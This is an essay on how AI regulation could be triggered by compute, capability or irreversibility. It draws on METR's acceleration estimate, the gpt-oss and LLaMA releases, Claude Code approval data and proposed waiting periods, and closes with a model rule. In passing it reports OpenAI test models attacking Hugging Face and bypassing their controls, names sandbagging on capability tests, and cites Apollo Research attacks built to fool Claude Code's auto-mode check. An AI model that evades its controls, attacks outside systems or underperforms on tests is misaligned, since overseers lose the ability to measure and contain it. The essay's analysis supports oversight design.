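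Anthropic has to apply such a measurement to its own threshold, which is a doubling in the rate of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extends well to both sides. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks it already has.

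Outsiders can't easily settle the question. Anthropic was entitled to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Regulating the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to large developers instead of classifying models. A law could identify these developers by how much they spend on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, such as how it protects its weights, what it lets its models do internally and whether it listens to worried employees. A covered company would have the same duties even if it changed how it trained its models.

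A spending trigger is easy to check from accounts and covers in-house work from the start. It is also harder to avoid than a compute threshold, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier can't cut its budget to escape regulation. The heaviest duties in the American state laws already depend on revenue as well as compute. But revenue is a worse measure than spending, because a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars may have nothing to sell yet.

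Regulating only large developers misses small ones that can also do lasting damage. A ten-person company could remove the safety training from someone else's open-weight model and publish the result. It would spend very little, and nobody could withdraw the model once it was published. A trigger based on developer size also doesn't identify which of a company's many decisions deserve a close look.

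### The three triggers on the same tests

| | Compute | Capability | Irreversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When an assessor can tell | Before training | During or after training | Before a release or a single action; often only afterwards for a deployment |
| Cost of assessment | Minutes for an estimate | Weeks of expert work | Seconds for a label, months for drills |
| How someone could game it | Distil a larger model, or stop just below the line | Test weakly, or train on the test | Describe the possible losses too narrowly |
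| What it misses | Efficient models and dangerous uses of ordinary ones | Abilities that nobody tested, and what a model has permission to do | Severe harm that people can reverse |
| Use inside the company | Covered in California, mostly not in the EU | Covered by some company policies, mainly at higher levels | Covered only if an internal act has lasting effects |

The timing in the first row matters most. Compute gives the earliest warning, but it indicates only that a model will be large. A capability test comes later and provides more information about the model. Reversibility depends on the developer's next step, so it can change several times for one model, as the developer first lets staff use it, then sells access and perhaps finally publishes the weights.

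A model may affect the result of its own capability test, which is a problem the other triggers don't have. For example, a model can't change how many FLOP went into its training. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, as an area that needs more research.

Irreversibility is easy to assess only when the question is narrow, such as whether a developer plans to publish weights. It is harder to decide whether an agent's action is reversible, as the disputed labels in Waghmare and Sufi's registry showed. For a deployment, the person filling in the form can usually find some reversible loss and write about that, as two Canadian departments did.

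### Four cases

| Case | Compute | Capability | Irreversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large model kept in-house | Yes in California | Yes, if the policy covers internal use and tests reveal the ability | Not for training as such |
| Small open-weight model | No | Only if it reaches a threshold | Yes |
| Ordinary model that makes payments | No | No | Yes, for each final payment |
| Frontier chatbot | Yes | Probably | Not for the release itself |

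If a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lets only its own researchers use it, SB 53 requires the company to tell California about catastrophic risks from that use. The EU's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. A rule that applied only to irreversible releases would not cover this model, because the company hasn't released the weights.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why that would be a mistake. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test them fully, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Requiring a person to approve each irreversible action wouldn't have helped either, because the models bypassed their controls instead of asking for approval. The useful measure would have been stronger isolation before the test began. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now recommends requiring structured safety documentation before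 a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That trigger would apply whether or not anyone had found a dangerous ability. It might also help with AI that improves itself, a risk OpenAI's framework describes as potentially irremediable.

The second case resembles gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that, so the total was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet the model came close to OpenAI's best closed model on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI tested it thoroughly before publishing the weights, but under a trigger based only on compute, a less careful company could have published the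 same model without testing it.

For models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act exempts developers that publish weights under a free licence from some of the documentation duties that apply to closed models, because outsiders can examine an open model for themselves. But this means that open models, which nobody can recall, get less scrutiny before release than closed ones.

In the third case, a wholesaler gives a cheap model permission to pay its suppliers. The model can't help anyone build a weapon, so the frontier rules don't cover it. If it makes 200 payments a day averaging $900 and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong company, it misdirects about $180 a day. Only the irreversibility trigger applies, but the damage is small and falls mainly on the wholesaler, which can set a spending cap. The example supports using irreversibility inside firms and in payment rules, but it doesn't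 justify putting the wholesaler's model under the supervision that Astra needs.

The frontier chatbot is the hardest case for an irreversibility trigger. Its developer can withdraw it within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a rule based on whether the release is reversible wouldn't trigger oversight. But withdrawal can't undo the harm if the chatbot has already helped someone kill people. A capability trigger is clearly better here because it is based on what the model could help people do.

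### Combining the triggers

The EU already uses compute to decide which models to examine more closely and capability to decide what happens to them. CSET (2025) explains that developers who sign the Code of Practice must compare the risks of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP against capability-based tiers they defined in advance. Developers choose how much risk is acceptable, but they can't quietly change that level just before a launch.

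Irreversibility could be the third step, used to decide whether a developer may release a model while doubts remain. Suppose Astra had been an open-weight model with the same test results. Its safeguards included monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced abilities and the power to stop a task. None of these would have worked on someone else's computer, and users could have undone the training that made the model refuse requests. OpenAI might reasonably have decided that the hosted version was safe enough after 27 days and that the open version wasn't. Both versions would have had the same capability, so a trigger based only on capability wouldn't explain the different decisions.

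This order also works when test results are uncertain. If tests can't rule out a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the developer can give a few users access, watch what happens and withdraw the model if necessary. For an open-weight model, an inconclusive test is a reason to wait if further tests are due and could change the decision.

Simply putting the triggers in sequence has a serious flaw, though. If compute comes first, a model like gpt-oss-120b never reaches the second step. The compute line should therefore be lower for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, say 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵. This would mean more testing, but not for everyone. Suppose developers release 200 models a year above 10²⁴ FLOP, including 60 open ones, and that 40 of the 200 are above 10²⁵, including 15 open ones:

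| Which models need a capability test | Tests a year |
| --- | --- |
| All above 10²⁵ | 40 |
| Hosted models above 10²⁵ and open ones above 10²⁴ | 85 |
| All above 10²⁴ | 200 |

Many of the extra 45 tests would fall on universities and small companies, so a short screening test would have to come first. Otherwise the cost could stop harmless projects.

In-house work needs a different combination of triggers, because a dangerous model can do damage before anyone plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and the company now requires a review before a model moves from one to the next. Each move exposes more people and systems to the model, so a review is worthwhile even if the company could reverse the move.

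### The case for leaving irreversibility out

A legislator could get most of these benefits without using the word "irreversible". Whether a model release can be reversed depends on whether the developer publishes the weights, so a statute could set a lower compute threshold for open-weight models. For agents, it could list a few actions that trigger oversight, such as bank transfers and permanent deletions. These rules would avoid arguments about baselines, cost limits and what counts as equivalent.

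The word "irreversible" also adds little to a trigger for the most severe harms. California's law concerns disasters that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Almost any event that kills 50 people is irreversible, so a severity threshold already covers it. For minor events, the word extends the trigger to misdirected invoices and ordinary emails.

An irreversibility trigger could weaken oversight. A company with a hosted chatbot might argue that its product deserves a lighter check because the company can switch it off, and a regulator used to asking about reversibility might agree. The burden would fall mostly on open-weight developers, whose models let researchers study AI independently and let hospitals keep patients' data on their own computers. If a comparable open model usually appears within a few months anyway, holding one back might give the public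 only a short delay.

These are strong reasons not to make irreversibility a trigger by itself, and the chatbot case alone would probably be enough. They are weaker reasons not to use irreversibility to decide when scrutiny has to happen. We can't decide that from severity, because a hosted and an open version of Astra could cause equally severe harm, but only the developer of the hosted version could fix a safeguard after launch.

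A fixed list of acts also has gaps that a definition based on effects would cover. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had leaked the weights and anyone could download them. A statute that named only public releases wouldn't have applied to Meta's decision to share the weights, even though that decision was its last chance to keep control of them.

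## What would an irreversibility rule for AI have to specify?

A rule based on effects could have covered Meta's decision to share LLaMA's weights with researchers. Such a rule would have to specify whether it applies to single actions, whole deployments or releases, and when each is assessed. It would also have to specify who classifies a step, who checks the classification, what scrutiny follows, and what happens when nobody knows whether the step is reversible. Environmental law, medicine and finance have tested answers to most of these questions, but each relies on something that AI often lacks. Environmental agencies have a public proposal to examine, doctors have one patient and records of thousands of earlier ones, and banks have a legal moment at which a payment becomes final.

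### What to judge, and when

Finance offers the best model for an AI agent's actions, because a drafter can require a check just before a payment becomes final. No law defines when sending an email or deleting a file becomes final, but the company that runs the service can create a recovery window, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. A rule could count an action as irreversible only if its recovery window is shorter than the time people usually need to notice a mistake. Companies would then have a reason to lengthen the window.

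A release also has a clear moment, when the first copy of the weights leaves the developer's control. The oil-lease cases required a review before the government gave up its power to refuse drilling, and a rule for AI could be worded the same way. Under that wording, Meta would have needed a review before it sent the weights to the first researcher. The rule should exempt copies on rented servers that the developer can still lock or erase, or it would cover almost every company that trains a model in the cloud.

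AI deployments rarely become irreversible at a single moment. A benefits office can still manage without its new system the day after launch, but it loses that ability when it shuts down the old software or when the last employees who know the manual process leave. The closest precedent is the Endangered Species Act's interim bar, under which an agency may spend money on a project during consultation but may not close off the alternatives. Similarly, the benefits office could launch its system but keep the old process working until the office had passed a recovery drill.

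Medicine is a poor guide here because a surgeon's mistake mostly harms one patient, who agreed to the operation and whom the surgeon can examine afterwards. A wrong benefits decision can also harm the claimant's children and landlord, none of whom agreed to it.

Whichever unit the drafter chooses, linked steps have to count as one, or developers could postpone review by splitting a project into stages.

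### Who classifies, and who checks?

The organisation that builds or uses a system knows most about it, so it usually has to be the first to classify a step as reversible or irreversible. It also has a reason to call its own step reversible. US environmental law handles this conflict of interest by letting a project's sponsor draft the impact statement while a public agency takes responsibility for it. AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* draws on that tradition, among others, to propose a framework for public agencies that use automated systems.

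In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst considers impact assessments for private companies. Selbst thinks they are most useful when a project's effects are hard to measure, the people who could investigate those effects have too little incentive to, and the public has no other way to find out. AI fits that description. But companies will fill in the assessments with liability and profit in mind, so Selbst doubts that assessments will soon make them consider harm early. Regulators could still learn a good deal from the records, even if compliance is uneven. Outside assessors wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they would depend on the same companies for work.

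*On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* objects to the whole approach, arguing that such laws presume software guilty of discrimination until a business shows otherwise. The essay adds that a business using a language model to answer customers, write proposals and prepare invoices might need a separate assessment for each use, and few businesses could do that well.

Limiting the duty to irreversible steps with serious effects would answer much of this criticism. A plumber who uses software to draft invoices, for example, would have nothing to assess. The essay also argues that assessors must compare an algorithm with the human decisions it replaces, which is sound advice for any such rule.

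Sandvig, a researcher who studies algorithms, raised a different doubt in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published on openparliament.ca. Sandvig feared that a large share of algorithmic harms are unforeseeable, so no advance assessment would catch them. This is a strong objection to forecasting harm but a weaker one to assessing reversibility, because a developer knows that it can't get a published model's weights back even if nobody can list everything people will do with them.

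Environmental review also depends on outsiders, who can read a proposal, comment on it and sue. Companies usually plan AI releases in secret, and a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. An AI statement might therefore need a short public part, naming the proposed step and the losses that nobody could reverse, and a confidential part for the regulator.

Someone then has to check the statement. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that developers and deployers should explain which risks their supervision addresses, how it could fail and when they will review it. They also point out that correcting mistakes afterwards works only if someone can detect the failure and either reverse it or repair enough of the damage. A regulator could test companies' claims by picking a random sample of steps they had called reversible and paying an independent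 tester to try to reverse them on a copy of the system.

### Should AI need approval like a drug?

A stricter option is to forbid a release until a regulator approves it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Two weeks later, President Trump postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on the day he was due to sign it (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The order that followed in June rejected mandatory approval but set up a government benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities, which lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, according to an article in Just Security.

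Even supporters of approval rules for frontier AI think the rules need preparation. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering them, but it lists three urgent steps for governments and four more to pursue before they apply the rules.

An approval process like the one for drugs would suit only some AI systems. A drug company seeks approval for a particular use, after comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. Utah's acne system could go through a similar process. A frontier model has no single use, and nobody can run a trial to measure how often it would help someone make a weapon, so regulators would have to rely on tests of what the model can do. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval and stop further sales, but regulators would have to get the approval of an open-weight release right the first time because they couldn't undo the release.

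Critics expect that requiring approval would itself do permanent harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points to beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. The FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicts that mandatory vetting would add little security while harming innovation and competition. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that officials could use vetting to punish companies they dislike, a particular danger when the product generates speech.

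The beta-blocker case is good evidence that a cautious regulator can cause deaths that few people notice at the time, but it doesn't show that approval does more harm than good overall. The FDA's caution also kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s. Elsewhere, the sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Cato's worry is harder to answer for AI than for drugs, because a drug reviewer has to justify a refusal with trial results. A rule could limit favouritism by requiring officials to name the loss they fear and the test that would settle the matter, and by letting the developer appeal to a court.

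### What people catch when they approve

Many rules for AI agents ultimately rely on a person clicking "approve". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and it warned of approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless.

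Anthropic ran a trial with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

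| Who or what caught the command | Commands caught | Share of 1,053 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89% |
| At least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have caught only six more dangerous commands than the 937 the check caught alone. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

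Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work uninterrupted. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, and someone guarding a live database would probably read more carefully. But evidence from real use is consistent with the test results. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so differences between the users may explain part of the gap.

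The automated check has weaknesses too, and missed 11% of the commands in the trial. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, designed to fool it. When auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decisions back to the user. The user then takes over in sessions where the agent keeps attempting things it shouldn't, though a user who has seen few requests until then may be more alert. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

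A drafter shouldn't count human approval as a safeguard without evidence of what the approver catches. Manheim and Homewood make the same point about systems where a human is there only to tick a box. A rule could require organisations to plant fake dangerous requests among real requests, as Anthropic did, and set a minimum catch rate. For the worst actions, finance's hard limits are a better model than approval, because they block an order no matter who approves it. Auto mode has a few such limits. For example, it is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination.

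People may also do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of its individual requests. They probably rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently reading the plans. An organisation could have a person approve the plan and an automated system check each step.

### What a waiting period buys

A trigger can also impose a delay, and Anthropic began two such delays in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, says that developers should slow down, though he considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law that would bar developers from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and would let an agency extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version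 as an experiment.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Forecasters soon estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

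| Measure | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week training delay, during which other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A waiting period for every new model would postpone them longer because its effects add up over several generations, but researchers could still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but their agreement is weak evidence because both rest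 on the same group's work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, the waits would delay it by 84 days in total. He wants Anthropic to stop, and objects that it won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. Lifland would also prefer a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

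The training delay was meant to protect the weights from theft, which is a narrower aim than postponing dangerous AI. These criticisms are strong against a delay with the broader aim. Stolen weights can't be recovered, so it makes sense to finish the security work before training creates any weights to steal. Anthropic will judge for itself whether the delay worked, and the right measure is whether the weights are much better protected in January, not the number of days of postponement.

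The 14-day wait is harder to assess. If someone ran tests during the wait and could extend it based on the results, it could work like the gap between dosing volunteers in a drug trial, although thorough capability tests may take longer than two weeks. Without such tests, nobody would learn anything from the wait, as with Medicaid's 30-day wait before sterilisation.

### When nobody knows

Waghmare and Sufi's software treats an unrecognised action as irreversible. This is safer than Canada's lowest-score default, but the Claude Code trial shows that it has a drawback. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a long session. If 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' agents, a person gets eight requests. If the software also fails to recognise 5% of the actions, the person gets 58 and may be catching very little by the end.

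The default should therefore be strict but easy to rebut. An organisation could show that an action is reversible by undoing it on a test copy. Base rates, which medicine relies on, would work well for common commands, because thousands of companies run the same ones and could soon learn from a shared log how often attempts to reverse each one succeed. Base rates help much less with a new deployment, since another organisation may have better backups and more experienced staff. For open-weight releases, there is no record of successful recalls.

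### A model rule

A short rule might combine these choices as follows. The numbers are illustrative. The rule would supplement compute and capability triggers, which would still cover a hosted frontier chatbot.

1. This rule applies to three steps that could cause death, permanent injury or more than $100,000 of damage: an AI agent's action, the closure of a process that an AI system replaces, and the transfer of a model's weights outside the developer's control. Linked steps count as one.
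2. A step is irreversible if the organisation could not restore an equivalent state for everyone affected within 30 days, using staff and money it has already set aside. Compensation does not count as restoration. If the organisation does not know, the step is irreversible until a test shows otherwise.
3. The organisation classifies each type of step in advance and records its reasons. The regulator pays independent testers to check a random sample.
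4. An automated check must block irreversible actions that exceed limits set in advance by a person. A reviewer may override it only if that reviewer catches at least 80% of planted dangerous requests.
5. An organisation must keep the old process working until it has passed a recovery drill.
6. A developer must give the regulator 30 days' notice before transferring the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The regulator may add up to 60 days if it names a test and the result that would stop the transfer. It may forbid the transfer only on that result, and the developer may appeal.
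7. In an emergency, an organisation may take any step except transferring weights, and must report it within three days.

This rule would work badly in the following case. A charity adapts a large open-weight model to help rural clinics choose antibiotics. The clinics have no reliable internet connection, so they need the weights on their own computers. The regulator worries that the adapted model could also help someone make bacteria more resistant to drugs, so it names a test and uses the full 90 days.

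Suppose the model would save two lives a day, and the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a danger that would have killed 10,000 people. On average, the 90-day wait would save 10 lives and lose 180. Waiting is the wrong choice even before anyone knows the result, but the rule allows it because the regulator only has to show that the test could change the decision.

The drafter could add a duty to weigh the deaths caused by waiting. That would fix this case, but many developers could claim that their models save lives. The regulator would then have 30 days to compare estimates like these two, with little evidence for the one-in-1,000 estimate.
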